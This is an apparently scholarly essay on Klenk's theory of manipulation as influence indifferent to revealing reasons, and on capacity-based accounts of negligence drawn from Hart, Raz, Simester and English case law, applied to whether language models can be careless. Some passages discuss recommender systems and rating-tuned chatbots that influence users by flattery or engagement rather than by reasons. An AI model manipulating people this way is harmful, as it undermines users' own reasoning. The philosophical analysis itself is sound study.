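# Carelessness as an unused capacity, and whether language models can respond to reasons

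## Manipulation as careless influence

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers often place between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a man who wants a woman to change her plans, has failed to convince her with reasons, and is unwilling to use force. He might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of the choice he prefers, or make her feel guilty about her own choice.

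Philosophers agree on many such examples but disagree about what they have in common. One proposal is that manipulators are careless in the sense that they choose whatever means will work, regardless of whether those means help the other person see what she has reason to do. The proposal also matters for software, which often influences people without anything like a scheme behind it. But calling someone careless ordinarily suggests that they could have taken more care. Whether a language model could have done so depends partly on what "care" means and partly on what language models can do.

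A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. They then train it further on sample answers written by people and on people's rankings of the program's own answers, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer that people ranked highly. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this process.

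### Reasons, and influence that reveals them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase to explain a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. For example, someone may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason to keep quiet because it will embarrass someone in the room. What they ought to do depends on how the two reasons compare. Considerations can also count in favour of beliefs and feelings.

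A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. It differs from a motivating reason, which is the consideration that moves someone to act. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks will reduce obesity among children. That fact is a normative reason for the tax. But a corrupt finance minister might introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and her motivating reason is then the benefit to the company. In debates about manipulation, the reasons that an influencer may or may not reveal are normative ones.

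According to Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the dominant view is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert the rational capacities of the people they influence. Others hold that manipulation is always hidden, or that it is always an attempt to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, rejects all three views. A father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York may be manipulating her openly. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils will reach for it does not want them to make a mistake. Klenk therefore focuses on why the influencer chose one means over another, rather than on what happens to the target or what mental state the influencer wants to produce.

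In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation by two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method m, and she disregards whether m reveals to him whatever reasons he may have for it. The first condition excludes accidents, such as the intimidating effect of a very tall stranger. Klenk expresses the second as a thought the manipulator might have, though not necessarily consciously: "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons".

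Much of the account depends on what it means to reveal a reason. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk counts anything that makes a person more likely to act, think or feel as her reasons support, and to do so because she recognises those reasons. Arguments are the obvious example, but a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons too, so the account does not treat every appeal to feeling as suspect. Testimony also qualifies. Someone who tells a smoker that all the experts link smoking to cancer intends to convey a reason for stopping.

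The test concerns the means of influence, not its goal. A marketer who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a new medicine does not manipulate the people who walk past it, even if the marketer does not care about their lives. According to Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, a mother who cares a great deal about her son still manipulates him when she promises him chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now, because she does not mean the promise to show him why he should sleep. The example is awkward because the promise itself gives the boy a reason to go to bed, and he sees that reason clearly. The promise counts as manipulation only if the relevant reasons are those he had before she made it.

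Klenk accepts that the account is broad. Under it, much ordinary selling is manipulative, and so is much of what parents do with small children. He does not include wrongness in the definition, so manipulation could still often be permissible.

### The vote-seeking politician

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls the manipulator's fault "negligence" and turns the idea into two conditionals. The first is that if the influencer's method had not revealed reasons to the other person, she would have chosen a different one. The second is that the method she chooses does reveal reasons. Klenk counts anyone who violates either conditional as a manipulator.

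His hardest case is a politician who does not care about the environment at all but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they vote her into office. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, credits a case of this kind to Gorin. It troubles the older theories because the voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, and nobody has bypassed their reason or tried to lead them into a mistake.

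The politician satisfies the second conditional, since her arguments do reveal reasons to the voters. Whether she counts as a manipulator therefore depends on the first, which requires that she would have done something else if the arguments had revealed no reasons. If worthless arguments would have won just as many votes, she would have used them anyway, so the first conditional is false of her and she counts as a manipulator. But if the voters are good judges and worthless arguments would have lost her the election, she would have switched to something else. The first conditional is then true and she does not count as a manipulator, although her motives are the same in both cases.

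The conditional gives the verdict Klenk wants only if we hold fixed the arguments' power to win votes and remove just their power to reveal reasons. His wording omits that proviso, but his commentary supplies it. He says that manipulators may appeal to reasons, but are ultimately moved by the method's effectiveness. The conditional is therefore a rough test of whether someone chose a method because it can reveal reasons.

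The second conditional is harder to defend. Klenk introduces it by imagining that someone can influence the hyper-logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Mr Spock, so the first conditional does not apply, yet Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him. The second conditional does not secure that result, because a proof sent to Mr Spock satisfies it too. It does, however, count sincere people who fail to reveal reasons as manipulators, such as a teacher who picks an explanation because she believes it will make things clear but only confuses the class. Calling her a manipulator seems wrong, and *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) takes the opposite view, that only the influencer's motives count. On that view, a failed attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulation, while an influence that aims at something else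 and reveals reasons by chance is.

The manuscript is also inconsistent about how the two conditionals combine. At one point the manipulator violates one "or" the other, and a page later she violates one "and" the other. Under "and", the politician would not count as a manipulator. It seems best to base the account on the first conditional, with its proviso. That fits Klenk's 2023 paper, which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons.

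Some readers will doubt that the politician manipulates anyone. Klenk himself claims only "a lingering sense" that a trickster who turned to rational argument purely because it worked would still be manipulating. Readers who think a barrister isn't being manipulative when arguing well for a fee may not share that sense, and will find the account too broad.

### From "careless" to "indifferent"

Klenk called manipulation careless influence in his early papers and indifferent influence in his later ones, though his definition hardly changed. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the word because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas the typical manipulator plans carefully. For example, a fraudster may spend days wording a message to a parent so that it seems to come from their child in distress, without caring whether the message shows the parent a reason to send money.

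The old word also suggested fault, which Klenk had tried to rule out from the start. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* defines carelessness as "utter disregard" for revealing reasons, and adds that the term does not mean sloppiness, negligence or failure. Klenk compares it to being carefree about one's public image and making no effort to shape it. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, however, he writes of a norm of care that manipulators violate, and describes people who sulk and pressure others as those who "do not try hard enough to be persuasive". This implies that they could have tried harder. The papers therefore contain two ideas of carelessness, but the difference rarely matters for human beings, since adults who ignore other people's reasons could usually have attended to them.

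Klenk's standard example of manipulation by software is YouTube's recommendation system, which selects whatever will keep people watching. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because such videos hold attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch one. On Klenk's account, that is enough for the system to manipulate, whether or not an engineer, the company or the system itself intended the result. In 2020 he relied on the looser idea that such programs have states resembling intentions, but he now refers to the function that a means of influence serves. The appeal of dropping intentions is partly practical. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that an intention-free concept lets us identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator.

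Software can influence people the way the vote-seeking politician does. The nutrition app Cronometer emails new customers to tell them that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. That may well be a reason to log one. But if Cronometer sends the message only because such messages get the most people to act, then in Klenk's view it is aiming at the action and gives customers a reason only by accident.

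Language models are a less settled case. Klenk argued in 2020 that software may necessarily manipulate. Such a program registers correlations, such as that users between 25 and 30 tend to like travelling, and uses them to predict what will excite those users. Registering a correlation does not amount to grasping that one thing counts in favour of another, and something that cannot grasp reasons cannot aim to reveal them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) treats a similar result as a danger for Klenk's own theory, because a concept that made every generative system manipulative would no longer separate legitimate from illegitimate uses.

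The 2020 argument suits a program that matches customers to holidays, but it does not obviously carry over to one that writes out arguments and answers objections. What such a program grasps needs to be investigated rather than assumed. Klenk's 2024 claim that chatbots cannot yet adjust their output to any goal except predicting text does not help, because the same article describes tuning on human rankings. That tuning already favours answers because they are the kind people prefer, and people may prefer an answer because it shows them a reason or because it flatters them.

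### Absence or failure

A kitten mews to get its owner to open a tin, not to reveal the owner's reasons for opening it. If carelessness is merely the absence of the aim to reveal reasons, the kitten's influence is careless. Most people would find that odd, probably because the kitten could not have done any better. It seems less odd to call a doctor careless if she frightens a patient into an operation when she could have explained why he needs it. H. L. A. Hart's test for negligence fits the view that carelessness is an unused capacity, because it depends on whether the person could have taken the precautions.

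Klenk's argument about software depends on whether carelessness is an absence or a failure by something able to do better. A program's inability to grasp reasons guarantees that its influence is careless on the first view, but rules out carelessness on the second, whatever else may be wrong with the program. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether machines even have the capacity to aim to reveal reasons to human users, and suspects that most do not.

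Two abilities are easy to confuse here. The first is the ability to respond to reasons oneself, for example by recognising that a piece of evidence supports a conclusion and believing the conclusion for that reason. The second is the ability to choose how one influences people so that they can see their own reasons. The politician is good at the first, since she can tell a sound environmental argument from a poor one. Presumably she also has the second but doesn't use it. A gifted mathematician who cannot explain a proof to beginners has a lot of the first ability but little of the second.

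Probably nothing could have the second ability without some of the first. A layman can tell a smoker what the experts say without understanding the biology, but he still has to see that their agreement is a reason to quit.

An experiment that shows a language model a good argument and checks whether it corrects its answer tests the first ability, but carelessness in influencing others concerns the second. A model that passed every such experiment might still choose its words for their effect, as the politician does, though one that failed them all would probably lack both abilities.

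## Carelessness as a capacity left unused

Lawyers and philosophers have discussed unused capacities mainly in connection with negligence. On the standard account, as *Epistemic Responsibility and Criminal Negligence* (Greenberg, 2019) explains, people act negligently when they take an unjustified risk that they are unaware of but should have noticed. One of Greenberg's examples is Adomako, an anaesthetist who failed to notice that his patient's oxygen tube had become disconnected. The patient died as a result, and an English court convicted Adomako of manslaughter.

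Adomako did not choose to overlook the tube. We normally hold people responsible for what they control, and it is hard to see how anyone controls what fails to occur to them. The capacity reading is an attempt to explain how people can still be responsible in such cases, by treating carelessness as a failure to use a capacity for care that one has. Adomako could have noticed the tube, since spotting such things was part of his job, and that is why we can criticise him even though the danger never crossed his mind.

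### Hart's two questions

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the capacity reading its best-known form in 1961, in reply to lawyers who thought that punishing people for risks they had not noticed meant punishing them without fault. He said a court could avoid this by asking two questions. Did the accused fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken in the circumstances? And could the accused have taken them, given his actual mental and physical capacities? Hart argued only that punishing negligence need not be unfair if both answers are yes, not that the law ought to punish it.

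In *But What Does that Say About Me?*, Greenberg sees Hart's main innovation as treating mental capacities like physical ones. Nobody blames a man with paralysed legs for failing to jump into a river, because he can't jump. Mental capacities include thinking before acting, remembering what one has to do, and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. If someone breaks a vase and pleads "I just didn't think", we usually reply that he should have thought. Hart's explanation is that we believe he could have.

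The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, who reject Hart's view, imagine a couple named Sam and Ruth, self-absorbed social climbers who are giving a dinner party. They leave their small child in a running bath, go to greet their guests, and forget about the child, who drowns. Any reasonable parent would have turned off the tap and stayed, or sent someone else up, so the answer to Hart's question about precautions is plainly yes. The answer to his question about capacities also seems to be yes. Giving a dinner party requires remembering many things, and nothing in the story suggests that Sam or Ruth was unable to remember a child.

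By contrast, Elliott v C, an English case of 1983, concerned a fourteen-year-old girl of below-average intelligence. She poured white spirit on the floor of a garden shed and set it alight, and the fire destroyed the shed. The magistrates found that she would not have been aware of the risk however much thought she had given it.

English law at the time counted people as reckless if they gave no thought to a serious risk of damage that would have been obvious to an ordinary prudent person. Lawyers called this the Caldwell test, after the case that established it. The magistrates took it to cover only risks that would have been obvious to the defendant herself if she had thought about them, and they dismissed the charge. In *Carry on Caldwell*, Seneviratne describes how a higher court reluctantly allowed the prosecution's appeal. The judges accepted that the girl had shown neither deliberate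 disregard nor "mindless indifference", but considered themselves bound by precedent.

Strictly, Elliott v C was about recklessness, which normally means knowingly running a risk. But the Caldwell test had extended recklessness to people who never noticed the risk. In effect the judges asked Hart's question about precautions and left out his question about capacities. The girl and the parents all failed to take precautions a reasonable person would have taken, and none of them was aware of the danger. Most people would want to distinguish the girl from the parents, and only the question about capacities does that.

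The House of Lords abandoned the Caldwell test twenty years later. Two boys aged eleven and twelve had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, expecting them to burn out on the concrete, and had caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords thought it unjust to convict a child because of what somebody else would have foreseen. Their ruling of October 2003 required proof that the defendant was aware of the risk, as the Law Gazette reported in *Disclosure of information by prosecution*. This requirement protects the girl in Elliott v C, but the Lords did not adopt Hart's test, so it also protects an intelligent adult who could easily have noticed a risk and didn't.

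### Abilities and a fair opportunity

Hart also required that the accused had a fair opportunity to use his capacities. The philosopher Fernando Rudy-Hiller includes both requirements in his definition of control. He proposes that someone has direct control over an outcome if and only if she has the mental and practical abilities needed to bring it about and a fair opportunity to use them. She need not be using those abilities at the time, or even be aware that there is anything to use them for.

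Rudy-Hiller compares a negligent person to a goalkeeper who lets in an easy ball. The goalkeeper has caught many balls like it, he is as fit as ever, and there is no storm. His teammates blame him because he could have caught it. They do not think that he missed it on purpose or that he has lost the ability to catch.

Rudy-Hiller's moral example is Jim, who forgets that his car is due for its annual check and drives it for several weeks with poor brakes. Jim had the ability to remember the date, foresee what might happen if he forgot, see why that mattered, and take the car to a mechanic. Nothing made any of this unusually hard for him. Rudy-Hiller therefore holds Jim directly responsible for missing the check. Jim is also responsible for the dangerous driving, but only because it resulted from the missed check.

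Rudy-Hiller counts an opportunity as fair when the usual obstacles to using our abilities are absent or negligible, so that we can reasonably expect the person to use them. This avoids the circularity that would arise if "fair" simply meant that it is fair to blame the person. What we can reasonably expect depends partly on what morality demands and partly on facts about people, including how often experiments show they fail in a given sort of situation. If Jim had been overwhelmed by grief, he might still have had an ordinary memory but no fair opportunity to use it. Likewise, if criminals order a man to rob a bank or lose his wife, he is able to refuse but has no fair opportunity to do so.

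Since obstacles can be larger or smaller, fairness comes in degrees, and Rudy-Hiller thinks blame does too. This is sensible, though it means the capacity reading often won't give a clear answer. A noisy dinner party is some obstacle to remembering a child upstairs. It seems a much smaller one than grief, and parents have strong reasons not to let it distract them, but the definition doesn't set a threshold.

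Having the abilities and the opportunity to prevent an accident is also not enough to make someone careless when it happens. Suppose someone plugs in the office coffee maker and a hidden fault blacks out the whole building. She could perhaps have had an electrician inspect the machine first, but nobody expects people to have a coffee maker inspected when it looks sound, so she wasn't careless. Hart therefore needs his question about precautions as well as the one about capacities.

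### Raz on malfunctions

Like Hart, who taught him, Joseph Raz explained negligence by reference to capacities, but he did not require that the person could have done otherwise. Raz held that we are responsible for conduct that results from the functioning of our powers of rational agency, meaning our powers to respond to reasons, whether they function well or badly. If a driver forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car ahead, he is responsible for the collision because it resulted from a malfunction of his memory.

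Greenberg points out that this view is attractive because we don't have to settle whether the driver could have remembered on that particular occasion. That question quickly leads to the old dispute over whether anyone could ever have acted differently if earlier events determine everything we do. We would also have to decide what to keep the same when we imagine him remembering. We might keep his age and experience the same, but it's less clear whether we should also suppose that he was just as tired or distracted.

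Rudy-Hiller objects that Raz's principle makes too many people responsible. Suppose a woman has a stroke on her way to work and, as a result, forgets to warn a colleague about a dangerous machine. Her omission results from a malfunction of her memory, yet it would be wrong to hold her responsible for it. Raz excuses people who lack a power altogether because of a disability, but this woman had the power to remember and it failed.

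Raz has some room to reply, because he made two exceptions to his principle. One is for powers that are blocked or suspended, for example by sleep, drugs or amnesia. A stroke could count as blocking the woman's memory in much the same way. The other is for conduct outside a person's "domain of secure competence", which covers the things she can do easily and without excessive effort. A driver in the early stages of dementia might need a superhuman effort to remember his brakes, and Raz would not hold him responsible for forgetting them.

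That saves the principle only if we can tell a blocked power from one that has malfunctioned, and Greenberg notes that Raz says too little about the difference. The natural distinction is that a power is blocked when the person could not have used it, and malfunctions when she could have but didn't. If that is right, Raz's principle still depends on what people could have done, and it loses most of its advantage over Hart's test.

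Raz's idea of secure competence is still a useful addition to the capacity reading, because a person can count as "able" to do something he only sometimes manages. In *Nobody's Perfect*, Herstein (2019) gives the example of a layup, the easiest shot in basketball. He can sometimes make one, but he says he is no longer competent at it. If he tries in earnest and misses several in a row, nobody can accuse him of negligence. A professional who misses the same shots is open to criticism, because she can make them reliably and with relative ease. In *Accounting for Failure*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke likewise concentrates on failures to do what would have been easy for the person.

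The capacity that matters for carelessness should therefore be reliable. A student who once guessed the answer to a hard problem was able to get it right in the weakest sense, but it would be harsh to call her careless the next time she got it wrong.

### The argument that carelessness requires a capacity

Hart, Rudy-Hiller and Herstein all treat the ability to do better as a condition of negligence. The reasoning behind this can be put in five steps.

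1. Someone who is careless has fallen short of a standard of care that applied to them.
2. When we learn that someone could not have noticed what they missed, we excuse them and stop calling the failure careless.
3. The best explanation is that the standard applied to them only if they were able to meet it.
4. People are able to meet such a standard only if they have the necessary capacities and a fair opportunity to use them.
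5. Therefore, only someone with a capacity for care can be careless.

The second step has a good deal of support. Herstein gives the example of a physician who misses a diagnosis. If she never had the training to recognise the symptoms, or if the patient didn't show any, the misdiagnosis was not negligent. She may have been at fault for taking on a patient she wasn't qualified to treat, but that is a different failure, which she could have avoided. Elliott v C also supports this step, because even the judges who ruled against the girl were unhappy about it.

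The third step is easier to dispute. Perhaps people who could not have noticed are still careless, and we simply forgive them. English civil law has long worked somewhat like this. In Vaughan v Menlove (1837), a man built a haystack that caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. He pleaded that he had acted on his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent man. Herstein cites the case when he concedes that legal negligence does not usually depend on a person's competence.

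A defender of the capacity reading can answer that civil courts have a special reason for ignoring people's capacities. Somebody has to pay for the cottages, and it may be fairer to charge the man who built the haystack, even if he did his best, than to leave the loss with his neighbour. Making him pay doesn't require us to think badly of him, whereas criminal punishment usually implies criticism of the person punished. Ignoring capacities seemed so unjust in the criminal cases.

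We therefore seem to use words such as "careless" in two ways. Sometimes we mean only that what someone did fell below a standard, as the haystack did, and sometimes we are criticising the person for not doing better. The argument succeeds for carelessness as a criticism, but it gives no reason to withhold the word from someone or something whose conduct merely falls below a standard. Klenk's official definition of manipulation, as influence that disregards whether it reveals reasons, requires only carelessness in the first sense.

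Most manipulators also differ from most negligent people in knowing what they are doing. Sam and Ruth forgot, whereas the vote-seeking politician chose her arguments for the votes they would bring. But she too left a capacity unused. We can criticise her for ignoring the voters' reasons only because she was able to take them into account when she chose what to tell them. The same is true of a doctor who frightens a patient into an operation, whether she forgot to explain why he needed it or couldn't be bothered.

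The argument makes a capacity necessary for carelessness but doesn't establish that leaving it unused is sufficient. The legal theorist Andrew Simester objects to Hart on this point, because the mere fact that someone could have done better may not reflect badly on her.

### Thoughts that have slipped one's mind

Alexander and Ferzan think the capacity reading fails even for people as neglectful as Sam and Ruth. In *Against Negligence Liability* (2011), they argue that negligence is never culpable. They believe people deserve punishment only for choices over which they had fair control. Once the child had slipped their minds, Sam and Ruth had no choice to make about the bath, and nobody can remember something just by choosing to.

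Agule's *Minding Negligence* presents the objection as a dilemma. Imagine Sam pouring drinks while the bath fills. If he is already thinking about the child, he cannot make himself remember, because he already has. If he isn't thinking about the child, he has no reason to try to remember, since as far as he knows there is nothing to remember. Either way, he has no power to make himself aware of the danger by choice.

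Agule thinks that tracing a lapse to an earlier choice only moves the problem. Sam and Ruth might have realised, as they left the bathroom, that a party would distract them, and they could have set a timer. If they realised they might forget and did nothing, they knowingly ran a risk and were reckless rather than negligent. If it didn't occur to them, that is another failure to notice something, and it needs explaining as much as their forgetting the child. Rudy-Hiller stops this regress by denying that responsibility must trace back to a knowing choice. Jim can be directly responsible for forgetting his car check if he had the ability and a fair opportunity to remember it.

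The better response is that the dilemma proves too much. Agule points out that one could construct the same dilemma for motivation. Either I already want to get out of bed, and so cannot now make myself want to, or I don't want to, and so have no motive for making myself want to. It would follow that nobody who stayed in bed could have got up, and more generally that people can do only what they actually do, so something must be wrong with this form of argument.

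We can have a capacity even if we cannot decide to use it. Much of what we do depends on capacities that work without any decision. A competent driver checks her mirrors and brakes at a red light without first deciding to think about either. Agule suggests trying to attend to every movement while washing one's hair, which will probably slow one down. Similarly, parents do not usually decide to remember that a child is in the bath. The thought usually comes to them in time because their memories are working.

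We also cannot believe things at will. Greenberg borrows a case from the philosopher William Alston, who observed that no reward could induce someone to believe that the United States is still a British colony. Yet we criticise people for being gullible or biased and expect them to do better. Similarly, we tell people that they ought to be ashamed, although nobody can feel ashamed on command. It may be true that we ought to do only what we can do, but we can do some things that we cannot do simply by choosing to.

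So Sam's inability to summon the thought shows only that he could not use his capacity to remember by deciding to, not that he lacked it. Similarly, a goalkeeper who misses an easy ball is still able to catch, even though he doesn't choose when he loses concentration.

Two other critics of Hart, the legal theorists Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, doubt that appealing to unused capacities explains anything. They think that "Sam could have remembered" must mean that he would have remembered if something about him had been different, for example if he had been less selfish. In that case we object to his selfishness, and the capacity plays no part in the explanation.

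Rudy-Hiller replies that we don't have to imagine a different Sam. Someone can have an ability as he actually is, with all his faults, even when he fails to use it. The goalkeeper may be thoroughly dedicated, and his failure may have had no deeper cause in his character, but he was still able to catch the ball. This seems right. The claim that he could have caught it is about how he does with balls of that kind, and he stops nearly all of them. But the reply doesn't explain why he missed this one, and Moore and Hurd could fairly insist that the reason affects how much we should blame him.

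Alexander and Ferzan can also accept most of this and still oppose punishment, because their objection is about what Sam and Ruth deserve. They accept that the parents were negligent and deny only that they were culpable. It is hard to say whether people should go to prison for failing to use a capacity they could not use at will, but we can call someone careless without answering that question.

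### How we tell that a capacity was there

If a capacity can go unused, a single failure does not show that it was missing. To judge whether someone had the capacity, we look at what they have done before, how they manage similar tasks, and whether there is any sign that something was wrong at the time. Rudy-Hiller uses all three kinds of evidence in Jim's case. Jim had remembered his car check many times, and he also remembered other important dates, such as his tax deadline and dentist appointments. He had not suffered an aneurysm or a bereavement that would explain the lapse.

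Hart says we should conclude that someone could not have helped it if his history shows that his memory was defective or that he could not tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, or if repeated instruction and punishment have made no difference to him.

We don't look for any of this evidence with most adults, because we presume they have normal capacities. Agule discusses Jeri Dawn Montgomery, who was talking on her phone while driving near Houston in 2008. She noticed too late that she was passing the entrance to the highway, swerved towards it and cut off a pickup truck. The collision sent her car into another vehicle, and a passenger died. A follower of Hart can say, without first examining her driving record, that she was able to drive safely, because ordinary adults can and nothing in the story suggests she was an exception.

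The presumption is only as good as our reasons for thinking someone is normal in the relevant way, but the Caldwell test did not let defendants challenge it. In R v Coles (1995), a fifteen-year-old had set fire to a barn where two of his friends were sleeping. His lawyers wanted a psychologist to testify about his capacity to foresee the danger, but the judge refused to hear the evidence. The critics Field and Lynn, whose proposal Seneviratne reports, would have kept the presumption but let defendants rebut it by showing that they were incapable of foreseeing the risk. They made an exception for people who had caused their own incapacity, for instance by getting drunk.

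Repeated failure is harder to interpret than a single lapse. If a professional basketball player misses one layup, we think she failed to do something she can do. Herstein observes that if she keeps missing them for weeks, at some point we conclude that she has lost the competence and stop being surprised. He does not say how many misses it takes, and there is probably no exact number. It must depend on how good her record was before and on whether anything else, such as an injury, could explain the misses.

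A good record can also count in someone's favour. Herstein imagines two equally skilled surgeons, Ed and Ned, who each leave a clamp inside a patient. Ned makes such slips now and then, while Ed performs as well as he can 99.9% of the time. Herstein concludes that Ed has little or no responsibility for his mistake, since nobody could do much better than he does. This is awkward for the capacity reading, because the record that excuses Ed is also the best evidence that he was able to remove the clamp. It seems natural to say that Ed was careless on this occasion but isn't a careless surgeon, and that his patient still has grounds for complaint.

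The most difficult part is deciding which past cases are similar enough to count. We may find no successes if we consider only occasions exactly like the one on which someone failed, with the same noise and distractions, but if we ignore the circumstances, almost any ordinary adult will appear to have been capable of almost any ordinary precaution. Rudy-Hiller's appeal to evidence about what commonly interferes with people's abilities helps because it lets us discount a failure that happened under conditions in which most people fail, without excusing every failure that has some cause.

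We presume that Jim can remember dates because he is an adult and we know a lot about what adults can do. We cannot make a similar presumption about a newly trained language model, because we know much less about what it can do, and its fluency is a poor guide to its other abilities. To claim that it had a capacity and left it unused, we would need a record of its successes at the same task and similar ones, and some reason to think that nothing unusual interfered when it failed. This record is in one way easier to get for a model than for Jim, because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, without it remembering earlier attempts, and count how often it succeeds.

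## Accounts of carelessness that do not rest on capacity

A record of past successes can show that someone had a capacity and left it unused. Some philosophers think we need to know more before we criticise her, particularly whether she cared enough. Others think an influence can be careless regardless of what the influencer is able to do. They ask only why the influence took the form it did, and whether showing people their reasons was part of the explanation.

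### Simester's objection

Simester's objection to Hart relies on the difference between a bad act and a fault in the person who does it. Leaving a small child in a running bath is plainly bad. If Sam and Ruth had thought of the danger and gone to greet their guests anyway, their choice would have connected the badness of the act to them. They didn't think of it, so something else has to make the connection, and Greenberg explains that neither of Hart's two questions does. A reasonable parent would have stayed, which shows that leaving was bad. Sam and Ruth were able to remember the child, so they can't plead inability. But ruling out an excuse doesn't establish a fault, just as a suspect's lack of an alibi doesn't establish that he committed the crime.

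In *What Does It Say About Me?*, Greenberg argues that Raz's account has the same gap, because it traces the forgetful driver's collision to his own memory without explaining why this should count against him.

A defender of Hart could reply that failing at something easy and important already reflects badly on people. We criticise a goalkeeper who misses an easy ball without asking how much he cares about the match. But we are criticising his goalkeeping, and needn't think worse of him as a person. Simester wants to explain moral criticism, and "you could have done better" seems to be only part of what we mean when we blame Sam and Ruth.

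In *Responsibility for Inadvertent Acts*, Simester replies to the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, who held that we are responsible only for what we foresee. He says that responsibility requires a general capacity to recognise and weigh reasons, and that leaving this capacity unused can be a fault. Which failures are faults is a separate question. A man who forgets a haircut appointment because of an emergency has an excuse, but a man who forgets his own wedding because he is watching football does not. Simester put both cases to about twenty academics at MIT's business school, and all of them agreed.

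The two men may have equally good memories, so capacity can't be the only thing that matters. But the difference need not lie in how much they cared. Rudy-Hiller could say that the emergency left no fair opportunity to remember the haircut, whereas a football match is no serious obstacle to remembering a wedding.

### Wishful thinking and gaslighting

Greenberg finds a similar problem in theories of belief. Many philosophers think that although we can't choose our beliefs, we are responsible for them because they respond to reasons. Yet we also criticise people for some beliefs that don't respond to reasons properly. A wishful thinker believes something because he wants it to be true. Someone with confirmation bias gives too much weight to whatever supports her first hunch.

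We don't say this about victims of gaslighting, a form of abuse in which someone makes his partner doubt her perceptions and memories. He might keep telling her that she is tired or forgetful until she believes her memory is faulty. Her belief fits the evidence no better than the wishful thinker's does, but it would be wrong to criticise her for it. Greenberg says the same of a person who grew up in the Soviet Union under Stalin and dismisses Western criticism of the Moscow show trials as a capitalist plot.

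The wishful thinker is still reasoning, although his wishes distort the result. This is not enough to make him responsible, because the victim of gaslighting is still reasoning too and would then be responsible as well.

To fix this, Greenberg adds the condition that we are responsible for an unjustified belief only if it is unjustified because we cared too little about believing the truth. The wishful thinker lets what he wants override his concern for the truth. The victim may care a great deal about the truth, and her partner exploits that concern. The concern need not be conscious, and people can be wrong about whether they have it. A conspiracy theorist may sincerely say that he cares only about the facts when he is really moved by the wish to be the person who uncovered the plot.

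In cases of negligence, the relevant concern is for other people's interests. Greenberg draws on Simester and on the legal theorists Victor Tadros and Findlay Stark, who hold that failing to notice a risk is culpable only if it shows too little concern for others. A failure to notice can show this because what we care about affects what occurs to us and what we forget. In a story by George Eliot, Miss Asher's fiancé offers her jelly, which she dislikes, and she concludes that he takes little interest in her tastes. Sam and Ruth forgot their child because they were engrossed in their party and didn't care enough about the child.

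This concern reading explains Greenberg's cases well, but a capacity reading that includes a fair opportunity can explain most of them too. It is much harder to trust your memory when an abusive partner constantly contradicts you, or to judge a show trial when the state controls the newspapers. The wishful thinker faces no obstacle except his own wishes. Greenberg's cases therefore count against theories based on responsiveness alone. To choose between concern and opportunity, we need a case in which someone had the capacity and a fair opportunity to use it, and cared a great deal, but still failed.

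### What a lapse shows about concern

Simester's more recent view is that people are culpable when they respond to reasons defectively in a way that reflects a moral vice. Simester thinks forgetting is often evidence of such a vice, because we remember things better when we care about them. Manwaring (2025), in *Inferring Culpability from Negligence*, questions this view using Moore and Hurd's example of a devoted mother who forgets her child in a hot car. Manwaring also points out that forgetful people mostly harm themselves. If someone forgets her own doctor's appointment, we don't conclude that she is indifferent to her health. Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, absent-mindedly threw aside an alcohol wipe in an oxygen-rich chamber. It landed on a hot plate and started a fire that killed him, and nobody could think he was indifferent to his own death.

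Simester treats a lack of intelligence differently. Suppose a woman's children run off at the beach and drown. He thinks this reflects insufficient concern for them if she wasn't paying attention, but not if she didn't understand that the sea is dangerous for children. He argues partly that people can improve a poor memory or make up for it, whereas they can't do much about being unintelligent. But Manwaring points out that memory training mainly improves performance on tests like those used in the training. People also know from school roughly how clever they are, and can ask for help, whereas they may not realise how forgetful they are. So it is doubtful that we can sort mental failings into those that reflect on someone's character and those that don't.

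King (2009), in *The Problem with Negligence*, gives a more ordinary example. Nate is backing out of his driveway, still groggy, thinking about the day's meetings and a radio commercial. He doesn't see a child walking to school, and the car breaks the child's leg. Nate may have been a model driver until then, and the child may be a neighbour's son who mows his lawn and whom he likes very much. King contrasts him with a husband who habitually ignores his wife's interests. The husband's record is good evidence that he doesn't care enough about her, but Nate's single lapse is very little evidence of how much he cares.

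A lack of concern can explain why failing to look is a fault only if it means something more than a lack of attention. We normally distinguish the two in our friends as well. If a friend forgets a birthday once, we don't conclude that he doesn't care about us.

These objections are persuasive about isolated lapses, but they matter less for people like the vote-seeking politician, who manipulate knowingly. Manwaring accepts that knowingly doing wrong is much better evidence of a vice. The concern reading is therefore more plausible for someone who knowingly ignores other people's reasons than for someone who overlooks them once.

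### Whether negligence is a fault at all

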